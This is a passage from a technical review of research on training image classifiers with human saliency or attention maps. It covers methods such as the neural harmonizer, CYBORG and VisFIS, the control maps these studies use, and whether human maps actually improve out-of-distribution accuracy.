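Here $G_{rs}$ is the accuracy on unfamiliar images of the network with recipe $r$ and seed $s$, $A_{rs}$ is its agreement, and $\bar A_r$ is the average agreement for its recipe. $I_{rs}$ is its ImageNet accuracy, which the model holds constant. The last two terms cover the recipe's other effects and random error.

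The important coefficients are $\beta_B$, the slope across recipes, and $\beta_W$, the slope within a recipe. In the invented example with two families, ignoring the ImageNet term, $\beta_B$ would be +0.4 and $\beta_W$ would be −0.2. A single pooled slope would be +0.31 and would hide the negative slope within recipes.

About 85 independent networks give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3. The design has 96, or effectively 88 after subtracting the eight recipe averages, so it is just large enough to estimate $\beta_W$. It estimates $\beta_B$ much less precisely, because that estimate depends on only eight recipes. The main risk is that agreement with humans may vary too little among networks that differ only in their seed to show whether it predicts generalisation. A small pilot could check this before the full training begins.

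The researchers should choose the test sets, attribution methods and agreement measures before seeing any results. With five test sets, four methods and three measures, there are 60 ways to calculate the relationship. If agreement had no effect and the 60 results were independent, there would be a 95% chance that at least one was significant at the 5% level. The main analysis could use accuracy on ObjectNet and one attribution method that passes a faithfulness test on these networks. Methods from other families should then give a coefficient for agreement with the same sign. Accuracy on ImageNet-C would be a useful comparison because, if the shortcut argument is right, the coefficient should be smaller there.

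A positive $\beta_W$ across the recipes and attribution methods would be strong evidence that agreement predicts something beyond ImageNet accuracy and the training recipe. If only $\beta_B$ were positive, agreement might just indicate a good recipe, and knowing the recipe could be equally informative. The study would then need repeating with other architectures. Ideally these would include VGG19 with and without batch normalisation, because that comparison would directly test one of the most likely explanations for the 2019 result.

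## Does training on human selections improve generalisation?

Training on human selections can improve generalisation, but the gain varies a lot. It tends to be largest when the training set is small or contains a shortcut that people can point out. On the full ImageNet benchmark, the gain was about one percentage point in the comparison with the clearest control.

Experiments that change a network's training test a stronger claim than comparisons of existing networks do. Most of them add a penalty to the quantity that training minimises, which is called the loss:

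$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda\, D(\text{network's map}, \text{human map})$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ penalises wrong labels, $D$ measures the difference between the two maps, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to that difference. Setting $\lambda$ to zero gives ordinary training. If the architecture, images and training recipe are the same with and without the penalty, differences in size or normalisation can't explain a gain in accuracy, though they could for VGG and Inception. The penalty might still improve accuracy for some reason other than the human information in the maps, and ruling that out takes separate controls.

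### Penalising a known shortcut

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, introduced a penalty on gradients outside the region a network is allowed to use. For each training image $n$, a mask $A_n$ has the value 1 at every pixel that should be irrelevant and 0 elsewhere. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_n \log p_{n,y_n} + \lambda_1 \sum_n \sum_d \Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}} \sum_k \log p_{nk}\Big)^2 + \lambda_2 \sum_i \theta_i^2$$

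where $p_{nk}$ is the probability the network gives to category $k$, $y_n$ is the correct category, $x_{nd}$ is the value of pixel $d$, and the $\theta_i$ are the network's weights. The first term rewards right answers. The second grows when a small change to a forbidden pixel would change the probabilities, and the third keeps the weights small.

The loss doesn't require large gradients in the permitted region. A network that is confident about a digit may have small gradients everywhere, even at the pixels it relies on, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be.

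The main image test used Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a planted shortcut. Each image has a 4×4 grey patch in a random corner. The patch's shade indicates the digit in the training images, from white for 0 to nearly black for 9, but is random in the test images. A small network trained normally scored 99.6% on the training images but only 55% on the test images. With the penalty on the patches, its test accuracy rose to about 96%, matching a network trained on digits without patches.

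This is a gain of about 41 points, but under ideal conditions. The researchers had planted the shortcut themselves, so they could mask it exactly in every training image. People asked to mark what matters in a photograph might not produce such an exact mask, and might not know that a shortcut exists.

A hidden shortcut also makes it hard to choose $\lambda_1$. Researchers usually choose such settings by accuracy on held-out images, but if those images contain the same shortcut, the most accurate network may be one that uses it. Ross and colleagues recommend increasing $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms of the loss are about equal in size.

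They also removed the shortcut without any masks. They trained one network, found the pixels where its gradients were largest, trained a second network with a penalty on those pixels, and then repeated the process. On Decoy MNIST, the second network already matched the accuracy of a network trained on clean digits. But some later networks used the patches again, so a person would still have to decide which network to trust.

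A mask of forbidden pixels can't remove every shortcut. In *Learning to Look*, Yang, Bhusal and Rastogi (2025) report that the gradient penalty scores 99.0% on Decoy MNIST but 0.1% on ColoredMNIST, where it does no better than ordinary training. In ColoredMNIST, each digit has its own colour in training, and the colours are reversed in the test. The colour is in the digit's own pixels, so a mask that lets the network use those pixels also lets it use their colour.

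Yang and colleagues' own method reached 64.9% on ColoredMNIST. They used a model trained on images and text to map the digit's location in each picture, then reduced the map to a thin band around the digit's outline. The band encourages the network to rely on edges, which show the digit's shape. Their maps don't come from people, but the result suggests that a map that marks the right part of the object can discourage a shortcut with no location of its own, such as colour.

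### The neural harmonizer

The neural harmonizer is the training method that Fel and colleagues introduced alongside their 2022 comparison of 84 networks. It trains a network to classify ImageNet photographs while making its gradient map more like the ClickMe map of the same photograph. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1 \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big\| z(P_i(g))^+ - z(P_i(\phi))^+ \big\|_2 + \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda_2 \sum_j \theta_j^2$$

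where $g$ is the network's gradient map and $\phi$ is the human map. The last two terms are the usual penalties for wrong labels and large weights. The first term compares the maps in three steps.

First, $P_i$ takes level $i$ of a Gaussian pyramid, a series of copies of a map, each blurrier and smaller than the one before. Clicks aren't accurate to the pixel, so comparing the maps only at full resolution would penalise a network for harmless differences. Next, $z$ standardises each map by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, which removes the difference in scale between click probabilities and gradients. Finally, the plus sign sets negative values to zero, which leaves only the parts of each map that were above its average.

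To illustrate these steps, suppose a photograph of a husky has just four regions in a row, and the second level of the pyramid averages neighbouring pairs.

| Map | Face | Ears | Snow | Pine | Penalty, full size | Penalty, half size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | – | – |
| Network A | 80 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Network B | 40 | 80 | 20 | 20 | 2.31 | 0 |
| Network C | 20 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 2.31 | 1.41 |

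Network A has the same pattern as the person but at 100 times the scale, and standardising removes this difference. Network B ranks the ears above the face, while network C relies mostly on the pine. At full size, networks B and C receive the same penalty. At half size, the face and ears merge into one region, so only network C is penalised.

Fel and colleagues trained four networks this way on the whole ImageNet training set. Photographs without a ClickMe map counted only towards the classification loss. The vision transformer (ViT) improved most. Its agreement rose from 28.7% to 72.6% of the noise ceiling, and its top-1 accuracy was 4% better. Fel and colleagues describe the improvements for VGG16 and ResNet50 as similar but give no figures in the text. EfficientNetB0's agreement also rose a lot, but its accuracy barely changed.

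### How much of the accuracy gain comes from the harmonizer?

The 4% gain for the ViT may not all come from the human maps. The training recipe included label smoothing and mixup, which blends pairs of training images, and either can affect accuracy without human input. Fel and colleagues checked that ResNet50 and VGG16 trained with the same recipe but without the harmonizer matched their published accuracy. They report no such check for the ViT or EfficientNetB0. The gains for ResNet50 and VGG16 are therefore better controlled than the ViT's, which is the only gain with a stated size.

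They also didn't measure the harmonized networks' accuracy on corrupted photographs, ObjectNet or any other standard test of unfamiliar images. The accuracy gains are all on ImageNet's validation set, so they are in-distribution gains.

The experiment with partly hidden photographs came closest to a test on altered images. The harmonized ViT recognised animals from the visible parts much as people did, while the ordinary ViT needed to see more of the object to do as well. But the visible parts were the ones that people had marked as important in Clicktionary. A network trained to rely on such parts has an advantage when only those parts are visible, so the result might not carry over to a complete object in an unusual setting.

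It isn't clear how much the ViT's feature selection changed, either. Fel and colleagues also compared the two versions using attention rollout, which traces how a transformer's layers pass information from each image patch to the output. The rollout maps' correlation with the ClickMe maps was 0.393 for the ordinary ViT and 0.38 for the harmonized one. The large rise in agreement appeared in the gradient map, which the harmonizer had directly trained to match the human maps. Fel and colleagues suggest that harmonizing changes how a ViT combines information into a decision, rather than where its attention goes. Some of the rise may instead reflect a cleaner gradient, as with adversarial training.

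Raising agreement doesn't always raise accuracy. Serrurier and colleagues' 1-Lipschitz ResNet50 had higher agreement than an ordinary ResNet50 but lower ImageNet accuracy. The effect on accuracy therefore probably depends on how training raises agreement and what the network loses in the process.

### Training an attention module on clicks

In *Learning what and where to attend*, Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018) applied the human maps to a part of the network that directly controls which features it uses. They added attention modules to six layers of a ResNet-50. Each module uses the whole image to compute a weight for each feature map, and nearby features to compute a weight for each position. It combines these weights into a number between −1 and 1 for each feature at each position, then multiplies the feature by that number. A number near zero therefore suppresses the feature at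 that position, whereas a gradient map only describes what the network does.

The loss compares the attention at each of these layers with the ClickMe map:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda \sum_{l} \left\| \frac{R^l}{\|R^l\|_2} - \frac{A^l}{\|A^l\|_2} \right\|_2$$

Here $A^l$ is the overall strength of attention at each position in layer $l$, and $R^l$ is the human map resized to fit. Dividing each map by its length removes differences in scale.

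The researchers first trained networks only on the part of ImageNet with ClickMe maps. They then trained on the full training set, where about 15% of the images had maps. The table shows top-1 accuracy, converted from their error rates. They measured agreement using features instead of gradients, taken from the layers with attention modules, so these scores aren't comparable with those from the harmonizer.

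| Network | Accuracy, ClickMe subset | Agreement, % of ceiling | Accuracy, full ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 36.3% | 43.6 | 71.4% |
| ResNet-50 trained on ClickMe maps | 38.7% | 31.2 | – |
| Attention modules | 46.1% | 64.2 | 72.7% |
| Attention modules trained on boxes | 41.9% | 76.4 | 72.8% |
| Attention modules trained on ClickMe maps | 50.7% | 88.6 | 73.8% |

Training with ClickMe maps raised the accuracy of the network with attention modules by 4.6 points on the subset and 1.1 points on full ImageNet. The architecture is the same with and without the maps, so the attention modules can't explain either gain. The gain may be smaller on full ImageNet because the training set was larger, because most of its images had no maps, or because the researchers used a far smaller $\lambda$ and a different training setup. We can't tell how much each of these mattered.

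The boxes are a useful control because each one encloses the full extent of a ClickMe map, so it contains roughly the right area without the details. On the subset, training on boxes raised agreement from 64.2% to 76.4% but lowered accuracy by more than 4 points. Training the plain ResNet-50 directly on ClickMe maps lowered agreement but raised top-1 accuracy, although top-5 accuracy fell slightly. A change in agreement is therefore a poor guide to the change in accuracy, even when the training images stay the same.

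Linsley and colleagues also tested the trained attention on 2,055 photographs from COCO, a separate collection with outlines of the objects. The overlap between attention and the objects (IoU) was 0.26 with ClickMe training and 0.03 without it. The tendency to attend to objects therefore carried over to new photographs, but they didn't report classification accuracy on COCO, so this isn't evidence of better out-of-distribution accuracy.

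### Detecting fake faces from new generators

Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2021) tested out-of-distribution accuracy more directly in *CYBORG*, where they trained networks to tell real photographs of faces from computer-generated ones. This task is well suited to studying shortcuts because a detector can learn the quirks of one generator and then miss fakes made by another.

In the experiment, 363 people saw pairs of faces, one real and one generated. They said which was which and highlighted the regions that supported their answer. Combining the highlights from correct answers gave human maps for 1,821 images, about half of them real. The participants were far from expert, with an average accuracy of 69.2%. People in an earlier version of the experiment, who didn't have to mark anything, did no better than chance.

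The loss for each image is

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\big\|s^{\text{human}} - s^{\text{model}}\big\|^2 - \alpha \log p_y, \qquad s^{\text{model}} = \sum_k w_k f_k$$

where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct answer and $\alpha = 0.5$ gives the two parts equal weight. The network's map is a class activation map, an older relative of Grad-CAM. It adds up the last layer's feature maps $f_k$, using the weights $w_k$ that connect them to the answer, and rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1. Unlike Grad-CAM, it needs no backward pass to compute, which makes it cheaper to use at every step of training.

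Boyd and colleagues trained DenseNet-121, ResNet50, Inception-v3 and Xception with this loss and with an ordinary classification loss. They trained each version ten times, changing only the loss. The test set contained 600,000 generated faces, 100,000 from each of six generators. Training on the human maps significantly improved accuracy for multiple architectures. Ordinary training on seven times as many images didn't match that accuracy, and neither did replacing the human maps with masks of facial regions.

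This is the strongest evidence here that human maps can help a network with images from a different source. The comparison keeps the training recipe fixed, and the benefit appeared in several architectures. But the test sources were less new than the paper implies. It describes all six generators as withheld from training, although 500 of the generated faces in the human experiment came from StyleGAN2, one of the six. Three of the others are different versions of StyleGAN. The task also differs from ordinary object recognition, because the clue may be a small flaw in an ear or the hair, which a map can mark directly.

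### Guidance without human maps

Human maps are expensive, so some researchers replace them with maps that a network learns. *From Attribution to Action* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents ALIGN, which trains a classifier together with a second, smaller network that produces masks. The results are evidence about whether guiding a network's feature selection improves generalisation, but not about whether human selections do.

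The masking network looks for a mask $M$ that makes the following difference as close to 1 as possible:

$$f_y(x \odot M) - f_y(x \odot (1-M))$$

The first part is the classifier's probability for the correct label given only the region inside the mask, and the second is its probability given only the rest. If a bird alone gives a probability of 0.9 and the trees around it give 0.2, the difference is 0.7. Other terms favour small, smooth masks. The classifier then learns to make its Grad-CAM map match the mask, and training alternates between the two networks.

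This design has a weakness that human maps don't have. If the classifier recognises wolves by the snow, the masking network may select the snow, because that region gives "wolf" a high probability. Both of ALIGN's networks learn from the same training images, so neither can correct the other as a person could.

Hong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on one source of photographs and tested it on others. They used VLCS, which combines four photograph collections, and Terra Incognita, which has wildlife photographs from four camera locations. Each dataset gives 12 training-test pairs. The table compares the accuracy of ALIGN, ordinary training and three other methods.

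| | VLCS | Terra Incognita |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs where ALIGN was the most accurate | 8 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Pairs where ALIGN was less accurate than ordinary training | 4 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Average accuracy, ordinary training | 64.6% | 31.1% |
| Average accuracy, ALIGN | 65.9% | 31.8% |

The abstract's claim that ALIGN "consistently outperforms" its rivals both within and across sources is too strong. On Terra Incognita, the three other methods have a higher average accuracy than ALIGN. ALIGN does better there by AUC, which measures how well a classifier's scores separate the categories, and has the highest value in six of the 12 pairs. The gains in average accuracy over ordinary training are only 1.3 and 0.7 points, and individual pairs range from a gain of 24 points to a loss of 12.

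Hong and colleagues also tried masks from a general-purpose program that divides images into objects and regions. Within each of the four VLCS collections, a classifier trained with these masks was slightly less accurate than one trained without masks. They argue that such masks often highlight the wrong region because the program has no information about what the classifier is supposed to recognise.

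Another alternative is to train on human similarity judgements, as Muttenthaler and colleagues did in 2025. These judgements don't specify which parts of an image matter, so a gain from this training wouldn't show that human feature selection improves generalisation.

### Where should the gains be largest?

Hong and colleagues prove a result that helps explain when guidance should work. For squared error, the best possible prediction from a whole object is at least as accurate on average as the best prediction from part of it:

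$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y - \mathbb{E}[y \mid x_{\text{object}}])^2\big] \le \mathbb{E}\big[(y - \mathbb{E}[y \mid x_{\text{part}}])^2\big]$$

The same reasoning applies to a whole photograph and the object in it. An ideal network with unlimited data could never become more accurate on new images from the training source by ignoring part of the picture. Any gain in in-distribution accuracy must therefore come from helping an imperfect network learn from limited data, for example by steering it away from coincidences in the training images. This gain should shrink as the training set grows.

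Ross and colleagues saw a large effect of this kind in a toy problem with 5×5 images. Two rules each separated the categories perfectly: whether the four corners had the same colour, and whether three pixels in the top row all had different colours. When they penalised the network for relying on any pixel except the corners, it reached 95% accuracy from fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without the penalty. But when they penalised it for relying on the corners instead, accuracy was worse than with no guidance until the training set was large enough, probably because the top-row rule is harder to learn. Training an image classifier on human selections could lower its accuracy in the same way if people leave out an easy and valid cue.

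Shortcuts are different because collecting more data from the same source doesn't remove them. A million more Decoy MNIST images would still have patches that reveal the digit. Guidance can therefore remain valuable with a large training set if the shortcut occupies a specific part of the image and people don't select that part. The fake-face results fit this, since seven times as much data didn't make up for the missing human maps.

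Large benchmarks leave the least room for improvement on test images from the same source as the training images, and few human maps exist for them. Fel and colleagues didn't harmonize the largest models of the time, such as CLIP, because of the cost, and they note that doing so might require more ClickMe maps. A cheaper and more useful experiment would be to train a ViT with and without the harmonizer, using the same recipe, and test both on ObjectNet. If human selections keep a network from relying on background, the harmonizer should improve accuracy more on ObjectNet than on ImageNet.

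## Do those gains come from the human information?

Some of the gains depend on what the human maps contain, but others remain when researchers replace the maps with meaningless ones. A meaningless map can help because the extra loss acts as regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting its training examples too closely. A network that also has to match a map has less freedom to memorise the training images.

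Training the same network on control maps separates the two effects:

$$G_{\text{human}} - G_{\text{none}} = (G_{\text{control}} - G_{\text{none}}) + (G_{\text{human}} - G_{\text{control}})$$

Here $G$ is accuracy with human maps, control maps or no maps. If accuracy is 70% with no maps, 72% with control maps and 73% with human maps, two of the three points gained come from the extra loss and one from the human maps' content.

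### What each control map tests

The answer depends on the control, because each kind keeps a different part of the human maps.

| Control map | What it keeps | What it means if human maps do no better |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | only the extra loss | any extra loss would do |
| Centred blob | the tendency to mark the centre | favouring the centre is enough |
| Shuffled: another image's human map | typical shapes, sizes and positions | the match between map and image adds nothing |
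| Irrelevant: the human map inverted | the same regions, with their importance reversed | it doesn't matter which regions the map favours |
| Segmentation mask | the object's location | people's choice of parts adds nothing |

With shuffled maps, a husky photograph might get the map of a kimono. That map still marks a compact patch near the middle, so a network trained on such maps could learn to ignore the edges of photographs. If human maps work better than shuffled ones, the advantage comes from matching each map to its own photograph. Working better than noise is weaker evidence, because noise isn't even concentrated near the centre.

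Control maps can also harm performance. In a photo of a husky in snow, an inverted map pushes the network towards the snow and away from the dog, so human maps could outperform it without being useful. To show that the human information helps, human maps should therefore outperform both ordinary training and the best control.

### Random maps in visual question answering

The best-known case of control maps performing as well as human ones comes from visual question answering, in which a system answers a written question about a photograph. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, examined HINT and SCR, two training methods that make a network's answers more sensitive to the image regions people consider relevant. HINT uses human attention maps, while SCR finds the regions from people's written explanations.

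The dataset was VQA-CPv2, in which the common answers change between training and test. For yes/no questions, "no" is more common in training and "yes" in the test. A network that ignores the photograph and gives the most common training answer therefore does well in training but badly in the test. The table shows test accuracy, averaged over five runs.

| Maps | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 40.1% |
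| Human | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, redrawn on every pass through the data | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The differences between the kinds of map are not statistically significant. All the versions lowered accuracy on the training set, from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 75.9%. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the extra losses made the network forget which answers were common. They then got a similar gain with no maps at all, by adding a penalty on every answer, right or wrong:

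$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{BCE}(p, t) + \lambda\,\mathrm{BCE}(p, 0)$$

BCE (binary cross-entropy) penalises the gap between the network's score $p$ for an answer and a target, which is $t$ in the first term and zero in the second. The two terms together are smallest when $p = t/(1+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 1$, this halves every score and leaves the top answer unchanged, so the second term contains no information about which answer is right. Yet applying that term to 1% of the training set raised test accuracy to 48.9%.

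The experiment is less informative about whether human maps could help if a network really learned from them. HINT raised the rank correlation between the network's sensitivity and the human maps only from 0.01 to 0.10, and fixed random maps raised it to 0.05. Human maps also had a small advantage over random ones on questions that don't ask for a number or a yes or no. SCR scored 48.0% on those questions with human maps and 45.1% with random ones, though the network without maps scored 47.2%.

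The result applies only partly to image classifiers. ImageNet has no questions to exploit, and its validation set has much the same mix of categories as its training set, so forgetting the common answers can't explain a gain there. VQAv2, a version of the dataset whose common answers stay the same between training and test data, is closer to ImageNet. On VQAv2, every version of HINT and SCR lowered accuracy, from 64.4% to between 59.1% and 61.5%. The result applies more directly to classifiers tested on data that reverses a shortcut, since anything that weakens the network's fit to the training data could help there.

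In *VisFIS*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) replied with a method whose gains do depend on the human maps. It trains the network to answer correctly from the important regions alone, to produce low-confidence answers from the unimportant regions alone, to give unimportant regions little weight, and to match its gradient map to the human one. The table shows accuracy on test questions whose answers are distributed differently from those in the training set.

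| Training | VQA-HAT | CLEVR-XAI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.8% | 36.8% |
| Ordinary, with random regions hidden | 29.3% | 39.1% |
| VisFIS, correct maps | 31.2% | 43.8% |
| VisFIS, random maps | 27.5% | 33.3% |

Only the VQA-HAT maps come from people, who used a mouse to sharpen the parts of a blurred photograph they needed to see. The CLEVR-XAI maps are exact masks for computer-generated scenes. Random maps do harm in this method because they make the network answer questions with the relevant objects hidden. Hiding random regions is a fairer comparison, and the gains over it are 1.9 points on VQA-HAT and 4.7 on CLEVR-XAI.

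### Control maps for image classifiers

The best answer for image classifiers comes from *Training Better Deep Learning Models Using Human Saliency* (Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues, 2024). In it, the group behind CYBORG, the method that improved fake-face detection, ran CYBORG with several control maps on three tasks: detecting fake faces, detecting attempts to fool an iris scanner, and finding abnormalities in chest X-rays. The human maps for the X-rays came from radiologists' eye movements. The group trained DenseNet-121, ResNet50 and Inception-v3 ten times each with every kind of map. The table shows AUC averaged over the three networks, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

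| Maps | Faces | Irises | X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.536 | 0.881 | 0.735 |
| Random noise | 0.611 | 0.888 | 0.716 |
| Inverted human maps | 0.559 | 0.825 | 0.498 |
| Centred blob | 0.729 | 0.863 | 0.734 |
| Segmentation masks | 0.587 | 0.897 | 0.741 |
| Human maps | 0.696 | 0.922 | 0.757 |

Human maps outperformed every control for all three networks on irises and X-rays. Their average advantage over the best control was 0.025 on irises and 0.015 on X-rays, which is 60 to 70% of the gain over training without maps. This is good evidence that the content of the maps matters. Inverted maps reduced X-ray performance to chance, so the choice of which regions to favour clearly matters.

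The fake-face result is much weaker. Noise alone produced nearly half of the gain from human maps, and a centred blob beat human maps for all three networks. Boyd and colleagues explain that they aligned and cropped the faces, so the blob roughly matched the average human map. Their explanation is plausible, but it means the gain didn't require information about what people marked on each face. The original CYBORG experiment compared human maps with segmentation masks and extra data, and neither comparison would have revealed this.

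The 2024 paper also states that inverted maps did worse than no maps. On faces, this is true only for DenseNet-121. ResNet50's score rose from 0.526 to 0.554 with inverted maps, and Inception-v3's rose from 0.555 to 0.662.

These experiments used fewer than 2,000 training images per task, and none of their controls shuffled the human maps. For ImageNet, the closest thing to a control comes from Linsley and colleagues, who used boxes to train attention modules. On the full training set, boxes added almost nothing to accuracy while ClickMe maps added about a percentage point, which suggests that the finer detail in the human maps helped. But a box covers a larger area and has hard edges, so the two losses may have differed in strength. Training the harmonizer on shuffled ClickMe maps would be a cleaner test of whether its gain comes from the human information.

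### Gains without better maps

Even if the content of the maps helps, it may not help by raising agreement. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, using ResNet-18 networks on three datasets. Each dataset had a shortcut that they reversed in the test set.

In the first task, synthetic images contain one or two crosses, and a box in a bottom corner reveals how many. The second task is to detect an enlarged heart in chest X-rays from two collections. In training, 90% of the unhealthy patients come from one collection, and in the test 90% come from the other. The third task is to detect pneumonia, and the shortcut is whether the X-ray beam passed through the patient from the front or the back.

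The masks differ in how much human information they contain. The synthetic masks show where the crosses are, and the pneumonia masks are boxes that experts drew around signs of disease. The heart mask is a circle that excludes the edges of every X-ray, so it contains no judgement about any particular patient.

The researchers compared five ways of using the masks. The simplest, "Masked", trains on images whose pixels outside the mask are in random order. ActDiff shows the network both the original image $x$ and this masked version, and penalises any difference between the features $o$ that it computes for them:

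$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\big\|o(x_{\text{masked}}) - o(x)\big\|_2$$

The adversarial method has a similar aim, but uses a second network trained to tell the two sets of features apart. GradMask and the penalty from Ross and colleagues both discourage large gradients outside the mask. The table shows test AUC and the overlap (IoU) between the network's gradient map and the mask, averaged over ten runs.

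| Training | Heart, AUC | Heart, IoU | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Ross penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

AUC and overlap rose together on the synthetic images but not on the X-rays. Across the six rows, the correlation between them is 0.40 for the heart images and −0.21 for pneumonia, and neither is significant with only six points. ActDiff raised the AUC for pneumonia from 0.20 to 0.68, while its overlap with the experts' boxes fell slightly. That AUC is close to the 0.76 of an ordinary network trained and tested without the shortcut. GradMask had the best overlap but an AUC of 0.49, which is no better than guessing.

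Noisy gradients are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Viviano and colleagues also measured overlap by hiding parts of the image, and ActDiff's overlap on pneumonia fell by that measure too. But overlap with the pneumonia boxes never exceeded 0.17, so we can't tell from this experiment what would happen if a network's map matched the boxes well.

It is also unclear how much of the pneumonia gain came from the masks. In a wider hyperparameter search, ActDiff reached an AUC of 0.71 with the penalty's weight, $\lambda$, at about $10^{-12}$. At that weight the penalty practically disappears from the loss, although Viviano and colleagues suspect that it is powerful even at tiny weights. Some other part of the procedure probably produced most of the gain, perhaps the learning rate, which was nearly 600 times lower than for ordinary training. The experiments did not include a control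 with shuffled masks, which could have helped to settle this.

The choice of validation images also mattered. To select settings, the main experiments used validation images with the shortcut reversed, as in the test images. When the validation images had the same shortcut as the training images, ActDiff scored 0.33 on pneumonia, below the 0.37 of ordinary training. Masked training and GradMask kept their advantage on the heart images, at 0.78 and 0.74 against 0.64. The gain on the heart images seems more robust, but it came from the plain circle.

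*VisFIS* partly supports agreement as a predictor of accuracy. Across networks trained on CLEVR-XAI, average agreement with the correct regions correlated with accuracy at only 0.14. For individual answers, though, Ying and colleagues found that when the map was highly faithful to the network, the probability of a correct answer rose from about 12.5% at the lowest agreement to about 90% at the highest. When the map was unfaithful, agreement made almost no difference. Unfaithful maps can therefore weaken the overall correlation even when agreement and accuracy are linked.

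The same experiments show that correct maps can improve accuracy while agreement falls. Training only to match the maps raised agreement from 0.29 to 0.37 and accuracy on the shifted questions from 36.8% to 41.6%. The full VisFIS method was more accurate, at 43.8%, but its agreement was 0.23, lower than with ordinary training. Agreement also didn't help predict which networks would do well on the shifted questions. Accuracy on ordinary test questions correlated with accuracy on the shifted ones at 0.863, and predictions that also used agreement and faithfulness did no better, at 0.861.

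### More agreement, same accuracy

*Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (Knights, 2026), a single-author preprint, does include a shuffled-map control. Knights took ViT-B/16, a vision transformer already trained on ImageNet, and trained it further on 10,000 photographs with human fixation maps, which were approximated from mouse movements. For the control, Knights trained a second copy on the same maps but paired each photograph with a different photograph's map.

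On all five measures, the copy with the correct maps agreed with people more than the original network or the shuffled copy did. The human information therefore changed where the network's attention went, but its accuracy stayed the same on ImageNet, on the corrupted photographs of ImageNet-C and on ObjectNet's unusual scenes.

Knights supports this with Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the results are if the two accuracies are equal than if they differ. The factors are 222 for ImageNet, 242.8 for ImageNet-C and 89 for ObjectNet. They compare the tuned network with the original, not with the shuffled copy. A common approximation for $n$ images is

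$$\mathrm{BF}_{01} \approx \sqrt{n}\; e^{-t^2/2}$$

where $t$ is the difference in accuracy divided by its standard error. For ImageNet's 50,000 validation images the maximum is about 224, so a factor of 222 means almost no difference. If the two networks differed in correctness on 4% of the images, one standard error would be only about 0.09 points. The study is therefore large enough to rule out all but a very small gain on ImageNet. The ImageNet-C figure is less reliable. It is too high for the 5,000 photographs in that test, so the analysis must have counted corrupted copies of the same photograph as separate evidence.

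The training procedure makes unchanged accuracy likely, however. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - h_0\|^2 + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{attention map}, \text{human map})$$

where $h$ is the network's final summary of the image, $h_0$ is the original network's summary, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the difference between the two maps. The final layer, which turns the summary into class scores, stays fixed. If $h$ stays the same, so does every class score. The first term therefore rewards the network for keeping its old answers, including its mistakes. The experiment shows that a transformer's attention can become more human-like without lowering its accuracy, but gives higher agreement little chance to improve it.

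The change in attention was also small. People's fixation maps are more concentrated than the network's attention, and training closed only about a tenth of that gap. A larger change might affect accuracy more.

Knights then applied an equivalent procedure to a ResNet-50, using Grad-CAM maps and training only the last block of layers. Agreement fell from 0.39 to 0.11, and ImageNet accuracy fell from 80.3% to 68.7%. This doesn't test whether raising agreement improves accuracy, because the procedure lowered agreement. The fall in both is consistent with the 2019 claim, but the further training probably damaged the network's features, which would reduce both numbers even if neither affected the other. Knights did not train a shuffled version of the ResNet-50, so it is unclear whether the human maps contributed to the damage.

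Knights attributes the failure to the lack of a separate attention mechanism in convolutional networks. Lacking one can't be a general barrier, because the harmonizer from Fel and colleagues raised both agreement and accuracy for an ordinary ResNet50. The results may differ because Knights adjusted only the last block of an already trained network.
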